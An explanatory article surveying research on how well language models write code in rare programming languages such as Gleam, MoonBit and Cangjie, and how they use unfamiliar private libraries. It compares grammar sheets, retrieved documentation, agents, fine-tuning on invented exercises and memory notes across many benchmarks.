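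The idea came from work on human languages. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls the differences "instruction residuals" and notes that the method needs both official versions, which rules out closed models such as GPT-4o. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) reports that moving the differences between two versions of Meta's Llama model raised scores on an instruction-following test by more than 40 points.

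The method relies on the changes from Gleam training and from instruction training not interfering much with each other, which isn't guaranteed. It still worked in most cases. The average score on the hard problems, across both models and both languages, rose to just over 25 percent. The small Qwen 3 model went from 4.4 to 22.3 percent in Gleam, but in MoonBit its score stayed at about 20 percent and its syntax errors more than tripled.

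Some of the gain probably has little to do with knowledge of Gleam. The instruct version of the small Qwen 3 model is a reasoning model, so the differences should also carry over some skill at solving problems. Qwen 2.5 Coder's score on the hard Gleam problems doubled, but its syntax errors in Gleam fell by only a quarter. Even so, after training on fewer than 14 million tokens about MoonBit, Qwen 2.5 Coder was about as good at it as it had been at Racket without help, which is encouraging for a company with a private language and a modest amount of code.

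### What newer models can do

Current models can do much better than these older ones, which scored near zero. *SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) tested agents on writing 22 large projects in MoonBit, including file parsers, language interpreters and a logic solver. Each project needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 of the projects and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15. Six other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, attempted only the six easiest projects, and none completed more than two. Many of the failed attempts came close. Kimi K2.5, for example, passed an average of 92 percent of the tests on these six projects but completed only two.

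The best models are clearly much better at MoonBit than when they failed to write a short function, but it is harder to say why. They are better programmers in general, their training data probably contains more MoonBit, and as agents they could compile their code, run a tenth of the tests and resubmit after a failure. The projects have no Python version, so the results don't show how much harder MoonBit still is than Python for these models. The benchmark is also hosted by the MoonBit project, which has an interest in good results.

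In *Perish or Flourish?*, Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) gave three generations of OpenAI models the same 721 problems from the practice site LeetCode to solve in different languages. With its reasoning switched off and one attempt per problem, GPT-5 solved 61.1 percent in Java, 58.4 percent in Scala, 52.2 percent in OCaml and 42.3 percent in Haskell. The compiler rejected 24.3 percent of its Haskell programs but only 4.6 percent of its Java programs. Of the programs that compiled, 56 percent passed in Haskell and 64 percent in Java, so most of the gap between these two languages comes from programs that didn't compile.

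The gap between Haskell and Java grew from 8 points with GPT-3.5 to 19 points with GPT-5, but scores in the two languages rose roughly in proportion. The Haskell score was between 62 and 69 percent of the Java score in all three model generations.

For the strongest agents, the gap between common and rare languages can disappear on moderately hard tasks. *AoC 2025 LLM benchmark recap*, a hobbyist's report, describes a February 2026 test of ten models working as agents on the same ten puzzle parts in 12 languages. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each got all 120 answers right on the first try. All ten models had perfect scores in Python and Ruby, but only six did in Racket and four in each of OCaml, Elm, Elixir and ReScript, even though the ReScript prompt included a guide to the language. These were single runs, and an AI model helped write the report. Harder puzzles might also reveal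 a gap for the models that had perfect scores here.

### Scarcity and difficulty

Haskell is rarer than Java, but it is also stricter and very different in style. So a lower score in Haskell could come from a lack of training data, the language itself, or both.

Using the same tasks in every language removes one further explanation, which is that some languages got harder problems. This matters a great deal in practice. Dashbit's *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* cites a study by Tencent in which models did best in Elixir out of 20 languages, although Elixir is far from the most popular. Claude Opus 4, for instance, scored 80.3 percent in Elixir and 74.9 percent in C#, the runner-up. But Tencent appears to have used different problems for each language. On the hobbyist's identical puzzles, Elixir was among the four languages with the fewest perfect scores. (Dashbit is the company of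 Elixir's creator.)

The gap in accuracy between languages can vary widely by model. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models on identical contest problems in 12 popular languages. A large Qwen3 reasoning model solved 75.8 percent of the problems in C++ but only 47.7 percent in Rust. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 72.3 percent in C++ and 70.5 percent in Rust. This difference is more likely due to how the two companies trained their models than to Rust being harder to write, which should have lowered both models' scores.

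HackerNoon's *Comparing LLMs Coding Abilities Across Programming Languages* tested five models on 321 database problems in both MySQL and Oracle, two nearly identical dialects of SQL. LeetCode has 15 times as many published solutions for MySQL as for Oracle. All five models did worse in Oracle, by 10 to 19 points. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, scored 95.6 percent in MySQL and 85.7 percent in Oracle.

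This suggests that scarcity itself lowers accuracy, but some of the gap may come from models recalling published MySQL solutions to these exact problems rather than from greater skill in MySQL. Lang and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness, because LeetCode doesn't support Haskell or OCaml and so should have few solutions in those languages.

The most direct way to separate the two causes is to train models on equal amounts of each language. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 420 small models on seven languages, with the same range of model sizes and token budgets for each. They measured loss, the error in predicting the next token, and estimated how much would remain with unlimited data and model size. C# had the lowest remaining loss and Python the highest, so languages differ even when data is equal.

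However, loss is a poor measure of how hard it is to write a correct program, since Python is usually among the languages that models write best. Python offers many ways to write the same thing, which makes the next token harder to predict without making the task harder. Yang and colleagues did not measure pass rates in this experiment.

Training on related languages together also helps. Training on Java and C# together gave a loss on Java about a fifth lower than training on the same Java code twice. A model can therefore do better on a rare language with popular relatives than you would expect from the language's repository count, which fits the results for Lua.

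Scarcity can explain why scores in Gleam and MoonBit both began near zero, but it doesn't fully determine accuracy. Qwen 2.5 Coder's further pre-training included half as many tokens of MoonBit as of Gleam, yet the model scored twice as high in MoonBit on the hard problems. Giagnorio and colleagues note that MoonBit's designers meant it to suit AI models and that its function signatures look like Rust's.

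### Scripts that parse but are wrong

In specialist languages, the subject matter adds further difficulty. LAMMPS is a widely used program that simulates the movement of atoms, and scientists control it with scripts in its own small language. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, had eight models write ten scripts for each of three simulations. The models ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers checked in turn whether each script parsed (followed the language's grammar), ran for ten steps, and described the right physics.

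| Simulation | Parsed | Ran | Correct as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminum crystal at room temperature | 76 of 80 | 67 of 80 | 58 of 80 |
| Nickel heated until it melts | 69 of 80 | 57 of 80 | 23 of 80 |
| Niobium projectile hitting a target | 48 of 80 | 13 of 80 | 1 of 80 |

(The middle column includes scripts that ran only after the researchers replaced a faulty description of the forces between atoms.)

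Newer models have improved more at writing scripts that parse than at getting the physics right. About 74 percent of scripts from models released before 2026 parsed, compared with 91 percent from the three newer models. On the projectile task, 24 of the newer models' 30 scripts parsed, but none was correct. The only correct script for that task came from GPT-5, one of the older models. Experts checked the older models' scripts by hand, but the newer models' accuracy figures come from an automated check.

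A typical mistake concerns the speed of the projectile. The task called for 2 kilometers per second, but with the units in use LAMMPS reads speeds in angstroms per picosecond:

```
velocity projectile set 2000 0 0 sum yes   # 200 km/s
velocity projectile set 20 0 0 sum yes     # 2 km/s
```

Both lines are valid LAMMPS, but the first makes the projectile a hundred times too fast, a units mistake that a model could make in any language. Other scripts spaced the atoms 1 angstrom apart, a default value that fits no real metal. Some errors did come from the language, such as a `velocity ... add` command that does not exist. The study can't show how many of the errors come from LAMMPS being rare and how many from the physics, because it has no Python version of the same tasks.

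Holbrook and colleagues also turned their automatic checks into a tool and gave it to two agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five of the six resulting scripts were correct, including one for the projectile. In the sixth, Sonnet 4.6 made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in every direction. The script passed every automatic check, and only an expert reviewer caught the mistake.

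## Does a grammar sheet, documentation or example code in the prompt help?

Most programmers can't retrain a model for an unfamiliar language, but they can add a grammar summary, passages from the documentation or working example code to the prompt. All three help, though by very different amounts. In the most direct comparison, a grammar summary a few pages long raised GPT-5's share of correct programs from almost zero to about half.

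The comparison comes from *CangjieBench*, which Junhang Cheng and colleagues published at the software engineering conference ESEM 2026. Huawei developed the Cangjie language for its HarmonyOS system. Feng, Fu and colleagues describe it in *An Overview of Cangjie Programming Language* as a statically typed language for writing applications. Huawei first released it in June 2024 and released an official version in July 2025. The six models in the study all date from 2025, and most had seen very little Cangjie.

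### Five versions of the same test

The researchers translated 248 Python exercises into Cangjie by hand. Of these, 164 ask for a single function and come from HumanEval, a standard set of short problems. The other 84 ask for a class, a bundle of related functions and data, which counts as correct only if every function in it passes. GPT-5 solves 96.3 percent of the single-function exercises in Python, so nearly all of its failures on them in Cangjie come from the language.

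In the first version of the test, the model received only the task. In the second, the prompt also contained a 2,146-token grammar sheet that the researchers wrote, covering 20 topics, including variables, loops, hash maps and classes. In the third, the prompt instead included the three best passages from a search of the official documentation. The fourth used the same method with a collection of about 62,000 functions and classes from public Cangjie projects. In the fifth, an agent could browse the documentation with no set limit.

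Putting a grammar in the prompt is a few years old as an idea. In *Grammar Prompting for Domain-Specific Language Generation with Large Language Models* (2023), the model first chose the formal grammar rules that a task needed, then used them to write its answer. The Cangjie sheet is simpler because every prompt includes the whole sheet.

The study exists as a preprint and as a conference paper, and the scores differ. These are the shares of the 248 tasks that GPT-5 solved from a written description, with the average number of tokens it used for a single-function task:

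| Help given to GPT-5 | Conference paper | Preprint | Tokens per function (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.2% | 481 |
| Retrieved documentation | 26.2% | 29.8% | 4,191 |
| Retrieved code | 33.9% | 37.1% | 1,127 |
| Grammar sheet | 50.4% | 58.1% | 2,795 |
| Agent with the documentation | 66.9% | 80.6% | 391,745 |

The preprint and conference versions rank the methods in the same order. They differ most on the agent's results, and the conference figure, which works out to 139 of the 164 functions and 27 of the 84 classes, is easier to believe. In the preprint, the agent solved 57 classes, although GPT-5 solved only 35 in Python. Working as an agent might explain part of that gap, but it is odd for a model to do so much better in an unfamiliar language than in Python.

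Scores for the other five models come from the preprint, where the single-function results look sounder than the class results. On those functions, the grammar sheet was the best one-shot method for every model. DeepSeek-V3 went from 3.0 to 47.6 percent and Kimi-K2 from 23.8 to 62.2 percent. (Kimi-K2 was the only model with a respectable score without help, perhaps because its training data included more Cangjie.)

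Only GPT-5 did best as an agent. Kimi-K2 solved 44.5 percent of the functions as an agent, well below its score with the sheet, and Qwen3-Coder also did worse as an agent. These models were apparently not very good at choosing what to look up, which they didn't have to do when they were given the sheet.

### Why a short sheet beat a large library

Retrieval had far more material to draw on than the sheet, but the model saw only three passages of it. The sheet worked better because it contained more of what the model needed, not because it gave the model less to read. GPT-5's prompts for function tasks averaged about 2,500 tokens with the sheet and about 3,900 with retrieved documentation.

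The search depended on keywords the model wrote after reading the task. A program ranked passages by how well their words matched those keywords, giving more weight to rare words. But a Python dictionary is called a `HashMap` in Cangjie, and a list that can grow is an `ArrayList`, so a keyword search for "dictionary" can easily miss the page about `HashMap`. The researchers blame poor keywords for most of the problems with retrieved documentation.

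A search that matches meaning rather than exact words should suffer less from this. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*. They independently translated 155 of the same HumanEval functions into Cangjie. Without help, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 3.2 percent and Qwen3-Max 7.7 percent, about as few as similar models in *CangjieBench*. With one search of the documentation, they solved 40.0 and 46.5 percent, and with up to five rounds of searching, 47.1 and 52.9 percent. With documentation in *CangjieBench*, DeepSeek-V3 solved only 33.5 percent and Qwen3 only 12.8 percent.

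The models are not the same, and Shen and colleagues retrieved five passages rather than three, so better search probably accounts for only some of the difference. They did not test a grammar sheet, so good retrieval might match one, and the large gap in *CangjieBench* may be due as much to keyword search as to documentation.

Even with better search, a model looks up only what it identifies as unfamiliar. It may search for how to sort an array, but it is unlikely to search for how to write an `if` statement, because it was trained on millions of them. Even a short function needs a header, types, a variable, a loop and a condition, and the compiler rejects the whole program if the model guesses any of these wrong. The sheet supplies all of these rules, including those the model would not have looked up.

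### Examples or explanations?

Retrieved code examples resemble the task but show only the grammar they use, so the model has to work out the general rule from a few cases. GPT-5 did this fairly well and gained more from code than from documentation, but DeepSeek-V3 solved only 16.5 percent of the functions with code, half as many as with documentation.

Examples also had a slight edge over documentation in Gleam and MoonBit. Giagnorio and colleagues found that five examples reduced syntax errors by 15.4 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for passages from the documentation. They suggest that models learn an unfamiliar grammar more easily from code than from prose. A grammar sheet can combine code and prose by giving a short example with each rule.

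A complete program in the prompt can help a lot if the task is to change it. Shen and colleagues also gave models 32 Cangjie programs that compiled but contained one bug. DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 56.3 percent of them without any help, although it could write almost nothing in Cangjie from scratch. Most of each program was already correct, so the model could keep the existing syntax. This result is encouraging for work on existing projects, where many tasks are small changes.

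Retrieval works well when the language is familiar and only the library is new. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on four less common Python libraries, including Polars and GeoPandas. In each task, the model had to fill in one missing call. Documentation raised scores by 83 to 220 percent, and most of the benefit came from the example code rather than the descriptions or parameter lists. Keyword search was also effective, unlike in Cangjie.

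The size of that gain calls for some caution because the researchers built each task from an example in the documentation and, in the main experiments, left that example in the text the model could retrieve. They did this to find the most that retrieval could achieve. A model that found the right page could often copy the answer, and the shared wording made the page easier to find. More information doesn't always help, either. When Zhang and colleagues added the source code of the functions that a task needed, scores did not improve consistently.

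### Foreign syntax

The kinds of mistakes models made in Cangjie help explain the sheet's success. Without help, foreign syntax caused 83.9 percent of failures. With the sheet, that share fell to 30.0 percent, and invented library calls became the most common cause.

This mistake is easy to make in Cangjie because it looks so much like other languages. The forms in the middle column below are correct in Swift or Python, but a Cangjie compiler rejects all of them. The conditions and small functions follow the *Expressions* chapter of Cangjie's official specification.

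| Construct | Better-known language | Cangjie |
|---|---|---|
| Function header | `func total(n: Int64) -> Int64 {` (Swift) | `func total(n: Int64): Int64 {` |
| Loop | `for item in arr {` (Swift) | `for (item in arr) {` |
| Condition | `if item > 0 {` (Swift) | `if (item > 0) {` |
| Small unnamed function | `lambda i: i + 1` (Python) | `{i: Int64 => i + 1}` |

None of these differences is hard to learn. A model that writes `if item > 0 {` can already write a condition and lacks only the fact that Cangjie requires parentheses around it. A short grammar sheet can fix many failures because one line supplies that fact for every program the model writes.

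The fall from 83.9 to 30.0 percent understates the improvement, because the total number of failures also fell. GPT-5 failed about 95 of every 100 tasks without help and about 50 with the sheet. If those two percentages applied to GPT-5's failures, foreign syntax would account for about 80 failures per 100 tasks without help and 15 with the sheet.

By the same arithmetic, failures of all other kinds would have risen from about 15 to 35 per 100 tasks. The sheet may not have caused any of these extra failures. A compiler parses a program before it checks whether the functions it calls exist, so a syntax error often hides an invented call later in the program. Once the model gets the grammar right, the program fails because of the invented call instead.

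Two thousand tokens are enough for the core of a grammar but not for a whole standard library. This suggests putting the grammar in a sheet, since every program needs it, and retrieving documentation for the library calls each task needs. *CangjieBench* did not test this combination.

Software can also enforce the rules while the model writes, instead of the prompt explaining them. The system in *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) keeps a list of the names, fields and options that exist at each point in the program. Where the grammar requires a name, the model can choose only from that list, which grows as the program declares new names. This prevents references to anything undefined, the kind of error that remained with the grammar sheet. The model can still choose a real function that does the wrong thing. The method also requires control over how the model picks tokens, whereas a grammar sheet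 works with any model that accepts a prompt.

### When a Python solution makes things worse

In a second set of tests, the model had to translate a correct Python solution into Cangjie. With the grammar sheet in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 64.0 percent on the single functions without a Python solution and 44.5 percent with one. The drop is unexpected, because having a solution that already shows how the program should work should make the task easier.

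The researchers call this negative transfer, meaning that knowing one language interferes with using another. They suggest that the model follows the Python line by line and carries over conventions that Cangjie doesn't allow. For example, Python selects part of a list with `nums[1:3]`, while Cangjie uses two dots for ranges. A model working from an English description has no Python code to follow, and it loses little without it because it could have solved nearly all of these problems anyway.

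The effect was smaller or absent in other models. In the preprint, four of the other five lost 3 to 10 points on the same comparison, and Qwen3-Coder gained 4. GPT-5, run as an agent, scored about the same either way, with 87.2 percent from descriptions and 87.8 percent from Python.

The preprint's token counts raise a doubt about the whole comparison. GPT-5's prompts with the grammar sheet were on average 21 tokens longer in the translation test, for both single functions and classes. That is about the length of the extra instructions, but a Python class alone would normally take up hundreds of tokens. Either the counts leave out the Python code or the prompts did, and if the prompts did, the drop would need another explanation. The conference paper reports a drop of almost the same size.

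Shen and colleagues offer some independent support. With a single search of the documentation, the three models they tested scored 11 to 23 points lower when translating Java programs into Cangjie than when writing functions from descriptions. With an agent that could also run code, the gap was at most 6 points. However, the Java programs were different problems and may have been harder.

If negative transfer is real, it could be more persistent in language subsets, where the better-known language is the parent, than in Cangjie, where copying fails at once and in many places. This is an inference that none of these studies tested. A programmer who asks for Starlark will often supply an existing Python script, and almost every line of it will be legal Starlark. Copying would then mostly work, and little in the prompt would indicate that one recursive function has to change.

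Most of the code a model would normally write is still valid in a language subset, so the sheet could be much shorter than a full grammar and list only what the subset forbids and what to write instead. Retrieval seems less suited to this because a model won't search for a rule against recursion unless something indicates that one might exist. The list of prohibitions therefore has to be in the prompt from the start.

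### Ten attempts or one agent

GPT-5 got its best single-attempt score with the agent, but by the preprint's counts the agent used about 392,000 tokens per function, 140 times as many as one attempt with the grammar sheet. Around 99 percent of those tokens were input, because the agent reread documentation and its own history at every step.

When GPT-5 wrote ten programs for each function with the sheet in its prompt, at least one was correct for 96.3 percent of the functions, the same share it gets right in Python with one attempt. A single agent run solved 84.8 percent and used about eight times as many tokens as all ten programs together (the preprint's figures imply about 14 times). So with the sheet, GPT-5 could write nearly all of these functions in Cangjie, but it couldn't reliably get every rule right in the same program.

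Weaker models also scored much higher when given more attempts. ERNIE-4.5 went from 39.0 percent with one attempt to 77.4 percent with ten, and Kimi-K2 went from 62.2 to 90.9 percent, above the GPT-5 agent's score in the preprint.

The comparison favors the ten attempts, because achieving the pass@10 score requires tests that can pick out the correct program. Without tests, the expected score drops back to 64.0 percent. The agent gives a single answer, and ten agent runs would presumably also do better than one.

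A programmer can use the compiler to help choose among a model's programs. In the preprint, when GPT-5 had the sheet, all 110 of its function programs that compiled also passed their tests. Problems this easy leave little room for logical errors, so a programmer could have kept the first program that compiled. That won't work on harder tasks, where a program can compile and still be wrong.

The researchers recommend trying the sheet first and switching to an agent only if the code doesn't compile or needs complicated library calls. If about a third of the function tasks went on to the agent, this would save roughly two thirds of the tokens the agent would use on all of them. The tasks left for the agent would probably be harder than average, which would make the saving smaller.

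### Newer models and larger programs

These models are now at least a year old, and by 2025 some had already begun to learn Cangjie in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.2 percent of the functions in Shen and colleagues' test without any help. A single search of the documentation raised its score by 14 points, compared with nearly 40 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max. Documentation in the prompt helps less as models learn more of a language in training.

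Some models from 2026 still fail at obscure languages. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers Form, a language physicists use to manipulate very long formulas. Without documentation, no model, including the 756-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, wrote a single valid program on a set of tasks that depend on Form's own idioms. On another set, closer to ordinary symbolic programming, GLM-5.3 completed 46.9 percent of the tasks without documentation. A model can evidently know enough of a language to solve general problems without knowing the idioms its users rely on.

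A grammar sheet also has to be updated when the language changes. The Cangjie Programming Language UK Team announced version 1.1.0 in May 2026, with new syntax for cross-platform programs and changes to the standard library. A sheet written for version 1.0 doesn't cover these changes, and a model that relies on it may not check other sources.

It is less clear how much a sheet helps with difficult work. Even the special manual that Giagnorio and colleagues wrote barely helped Qwen 2.5 Coder with hard Gleam problems. That model was weaker than GPT-5, and the problems were harder than HumanEval's. On HumanEval, five examples doubled GPT-4o's score in Gleam, but only from 7.6 to 15.5 percent. In the Cangjie researchers' small trial on two real projects with many files, every model's success rate was close to zero. The models got the syntax wrong and failed to follow the interfaces between files.

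## Can models use a library they have never seen?

A company's internal library is a narrower problem than a new language, because the model already knows the language and lacks only the library's functions and rules. The usual remedy is again to retrieve the most relevant entries from the documentation and add them to the prompt. More elaborate versions split the task into steps and search separately for each one.

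Even when the search works perfectly, models often misuse what it finds. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang and colleagues skipped the search and put the signature and description of every function a task needed into the prompt. They wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda, a library for running Python on graphics processors. An average task needs between four and seven different library functions. The added documentation raised the score of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, from 27.2 to 37.9 percent on the ndonnx tasks and from 30.0 to 39.0 percent on the numba-cuda tasks.

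One failure involved the `multiply` function, which needs at least one ndonnx array as input. The task was to scale an array by a constant:

```python
return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)                    # type error
return ndonnx.multiply(ndonnx.asarray(x), gain)    # works
```

DeepSeek-Coder, a small model, wrote the first line even though the prompt included the rule and the entry for `asarray`, which converts ordinary data into an ndonnx array.

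### Training on invented exercises

Zhang and colleagues concluded that models need practice with a library as well as its documentation. A private library has little example code to practice on, so their method, PriCoder, has the model write its own:

1. Give the model the documentation for one to five functions and ask for a programming task with a solution.
2. Ask it to merge two or three earlier tasks into a new one that needs more functions.
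3. Discard any solution that doesn't parse, fails tests the model has written, or looks wrong to a model acting as judge.
4. Fine-tune the model on what remains, about 20,000 examples for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

Without the merging and filtering, when the researchers just asked DeepSeek-V3 for 200 examples, 46 percent had obvious runtime errors and 74 percent used fewer than four library functions.

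The table gives averages, in percent, for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. "Docs" means that the prompt described every needed function. The trained models received no documentation during the test.

| Measure | ndonnx, no help | ndonnx, docs | ndonnx, trained | numba-cuda, no help | numba-cuda, docs | numba-cuda, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed functions that the program used | 21.1 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 26.1 | 52.6 | 55.7 |
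| Library calls to functions that don't exist | 26.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Library calls that break the signature | 5.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Programs that ran | 25.8 | 52.6 | 55.9 | 23.9 | 31.8 | 58.4 |
| Programs that passed (pass@1) | 19.9 | 40.3 | 42.8 | 11.6 | 18.7 | 27.8 |

Documentation almost eliminated hallucinated function names, which are the easiest error to count. But the models used only about half of the functions that the prompt listed as necessary. Some programs may have reached the right answer without all of the listed functions, so this figure may overstate the problem a little.

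Few calls broke a signature, but a call can match the signature and still be wrong. The faulty `multiply` call, for example, has the right number of arguments and would count as valid. With documentation, about 4 percent of ndonnx calls either named a missing function or broke a signature. If each program makes five library calls, these errors can affect at most about a fifth of programs, yet nearly half crashed. Most of the crashes probably came from other errors, such as passing the wrong kind of data from one call to the next.

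Training did more to make programs run than to make them correct. On numba-cuda, the share of programs that ran rose from 23.9 to 58.4 percent, but fewer than half of the programs that ran also passed. Models still had difficulty combining calls into a correct solution. Training and documentation together gave the best results in nearly every case, but the best of the three models still solved only 56.4 percent of the ndonnx tasks and 38.2 percent of the numba-cuda tasks.

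Training directly on the library's source code cut one Qwen model's numba-cuda score from 16.0 to 2.4 percent. The source code shows how a function works internally, while the exercises show how to call it.

### When retrieval finds the wrong thing

In this experiment, real searches performed much worse than the perfect one. The three retrieval methods that Zhang and colleagues tested found 19 to 23 percent of the functions needed for an ndonnx task and 4 to 10 percent of those needed for a numba-cuda task. The simplest method lowered DeepSeek-Coder's ndonnx score from 20.4 to 15.0 percent.

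Irrelevant documentation can also make models fail tasks that don't need the library. One exercise is to check whether the keys in a dictionary are all lower case or all upper case. With numba-cuda entries in the prompt, a Llama model tried to solve it on a graphics processor and failed. On the full set of 164 such exercises, the same kind of retrieval cut DeepSeek-Coder's score from 71.9 to 47.1 percent. It is therefore better to turn retrieval off, or at least filter its results, when a task may not need the private library.

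Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *NovelAPIBench*, found a similar problem with single calls. They built 1,670 tasks around 856 functions that were new or changed in Python libraries after December 2023. They kept a task only if the model had failed it three times without help, and a program could pass only if it actually called the function in question. Here are the scores of Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, by what the prompt contained:

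| Information about the function | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Description of its behavior | 3.2% |
| Name and signature | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and signature | 69.5% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

The description probably did so badly because a model can't call a function without knowing its name, even if it knows what the function does. Examples show the name, the arguments and the surrounding code. The researchers had a language model write the examples, and scores fell when they replaced these with new ones, but examples still worked better than the description.

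When the model had to work from search results instead, it did worse even on tasks where the right function was among the five results. The other four may have distracted it. Fine-tuning on different functions made the model better at using information about a new function, but helped little when the prompt contained no such information. Reading documentation well therefore seems to be partly a general skill, so a company could train a model to do it once and then use that model with many libraries.

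### Keeping notes from earlier runs

Fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights, and the training data goes out of date when the library changes. In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) left the model unchanged and gave it notes from earlier attempts. They reused the ndonnx and numba-cuda tasks.

Their system, MemCoder, runs each program against the task's tests and saves the code if it passes. If it fails, a language model diagnoses the failure and writes a guideline for next time. One guideline is to convert raw inputs with `asarray` before comparing them, which prevents the type of error in the `multiply` example.

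MemCoder keeps separate notes on single functions, on pairs of functions where one uses the other's output, and on whole tasks. Li and colleagues chose these levels after studying programs that failed even though the model had perfect documentation. In one, the model called Python's `len` on an ndonnx array, which doesn't support it. In another, each call was valid alone, but the model passed a result with one value per row to a calculation that needed a different shape. A third divided by each row's sum when the task called for the mean, a mistake that has little to do with the library.

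Adding the notes to ordinary retrieval raised pass@1 by an average of 18.4 points across five models. The gain varied widely. GLM-4-Plus, the strongest model in the study, improved from 33.1 to 69.2 percent on ndonnx with one search method, but only from 49.2 to 51.3 percent on numba-cuda with another.

Removing one kind of note at a time shows which kinds a model relied on. GLM-4-Plus solved 71.1 percent of the numba-cuda tasks with all the notes, 53.5 percent without those on single functions, 54.6 percent without those on pairs, and 68.5 percent without those on whole tasks. So this model benefited about equally from help with calling functions and help with combining them. A small Llama model depended far more on the notes about whole tasks, and its score fell from 46.0 to 15.9 percent without them. Those notes contain complete working programs for similar tasks, so the Llama model may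 have been adapting these programs more than learning the library.

MemCoder's results depend on good tests. It learned from the benchmark's own tests, about nine per task, and many private projects have fewer. Li and colleagues checked 150 of its notes by hand and judged about 81 percent correct overall, and 70 percent of the guidelines about whole tasks. Poorly organized notes can lower a model's score. With the same retrieval, a general-purpose memory system cut GLM-4-Plus's numba-cuda score from 54.6 to 17.1 percent.

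These private-library experiments all used models well behind the current frontier. Older models are practical for such tests because a newer one may have seen ndonnx in training. The scores are a poor guide to how often the best current models would fail, though the kinds of error have probably changed less than the failure rates.

### Recall or reading?

A correct program doesn't show whether the model read the documentation or remembered the library. Renaming a known library was an early way to tell these apart, but it stops working once the renamed version gets into training data. New names that are simple synonyms may also be too easy to guess. *EVOR* therefore made larger changes in its tests, merging pairs of functions and creating new classes.

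Replacing the names inside a program can make models worse at predicting its output, even though the output stays the same. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), this change lowered nearly all the models' scores by more than ten points. The study also gave models familiar programs with new inputs. They sometimes answered with the output for the old input, but did so much less often once the names had changed. This suggests that a familiar name can trigger a remembered answer.

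Models also depend on names when they call functions. *Live API-Bench* (2025) replaced each function's name with "func" and a number but kept its description. Scores fell slightly on one of the three datasets and collapsed on the other two, though a model that relied on the descriptions should have scored about as well as before. An internal library with cryptic names may therefore be harder for models to use than its documentation suggests.

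Functions that have changed pose a different problem because the model has learned the old version. In tests by Liu and colleagues, adding a signature to the examples raised the score from 61.2 to 71.4 percent for functions whose signature had changed, but only from 68.5 to 69.1 percent for new ones. An example shows one correct call, which may not make clear what has changed. It also helps to have the model reason before writing or review its code afterwards for outdated calls and invented arguments. In tests by Ashik and colleagues, these methods together raised the share of programs that ran by about 11 points.

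### Learning from a tool's responses

Sometimes there is no documentation. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on simple tasks with two to four functions each, such as looking up the weather or computing an area. It replaced the function names with meaningless ones that differed from task to task, so that GPT-5 could not reuse what it had learned about them. In the version that described what each function did but not what parameters it took, GPT-5 scored zero because it repeatedly called the functions without arguments.

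The researchers then had a second copy of GPT-5 read the record of each attempt, including the errors, and write documentation for the next attempt. This raised the success rate to 86 percent, compared with 95 percent with the true documentation. When the descriptions were removed as well, the success rate reached 80 percent after an average of three or four rounds. GPT-5 could evidently learn from the errors, but did not do so until it had a separate step for writing down what they meant.

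GPT-5 learned much less when the feedback was vague. In a chess test, it chose among three unlabeled tools that suggested moves, one of them much stronger than the others. After studying earlier games, it picked the strongest tool 29 percent of the time, up from 25 percent. When the tools were accurately labeled, it always picked the strongest. A lost game could have many causes, so it reveals less about the mistake than an error about a missing argument does.

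Even good documentation often leaves out what a function returns. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a file tool with two functions, `open(path)` and `read(handle)`. An agent that doesn't know what a handle is may pass the file's name to `read`, fail, and repeat the mistake in the next task. The paper's system lets the model try its tools in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, before it starts work. At each step of a task, the system shows the model up to three relevant responses from those trials. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 41.75 to 49.75 percent on 800 tasks, with only 9 percent more tokens, including those used in the sandbox.

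### How well do models experiment?

All of this depends on choosing the right things to try. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) tested that skill directly with 741 short Python functions. The model could not see a function's code or its real name. It received two example input-output pairs and could then try up to 25 inputs of its own. After each result, it revised its hypothesis and decided whether to continue. When it stopped, it described what the function did.

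A language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. The best performer, which the study calls Claude-4-Opus, scored 2 or lower on more than 45 percent of the functions. About a quarter of the functions remained unsolved even when taking the best answer from any model for each one. Most models did no better with their own experiments than with the two starting examples alone, and the five that improved gained little.

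The researchers used an AI agent to classify every failure of the three strongest models:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Too little exploration | 48.7% |
| Faulty reasoning about the results | 43.3% |
| Invented evidence | 0.7% |
| Badly formed inputs | 0.0% |
| Other | 7.3% |

Claude-4-Opus tested a hidden function that removes every plus sign from text. It tried `World`, `world`, `HELLO`, `test` and the number 42, which produced an error, and concluded that the function returns text unchanged. This conclusion fit every result, but a single input containing all the punctuation on a keyboard would have disproved it.

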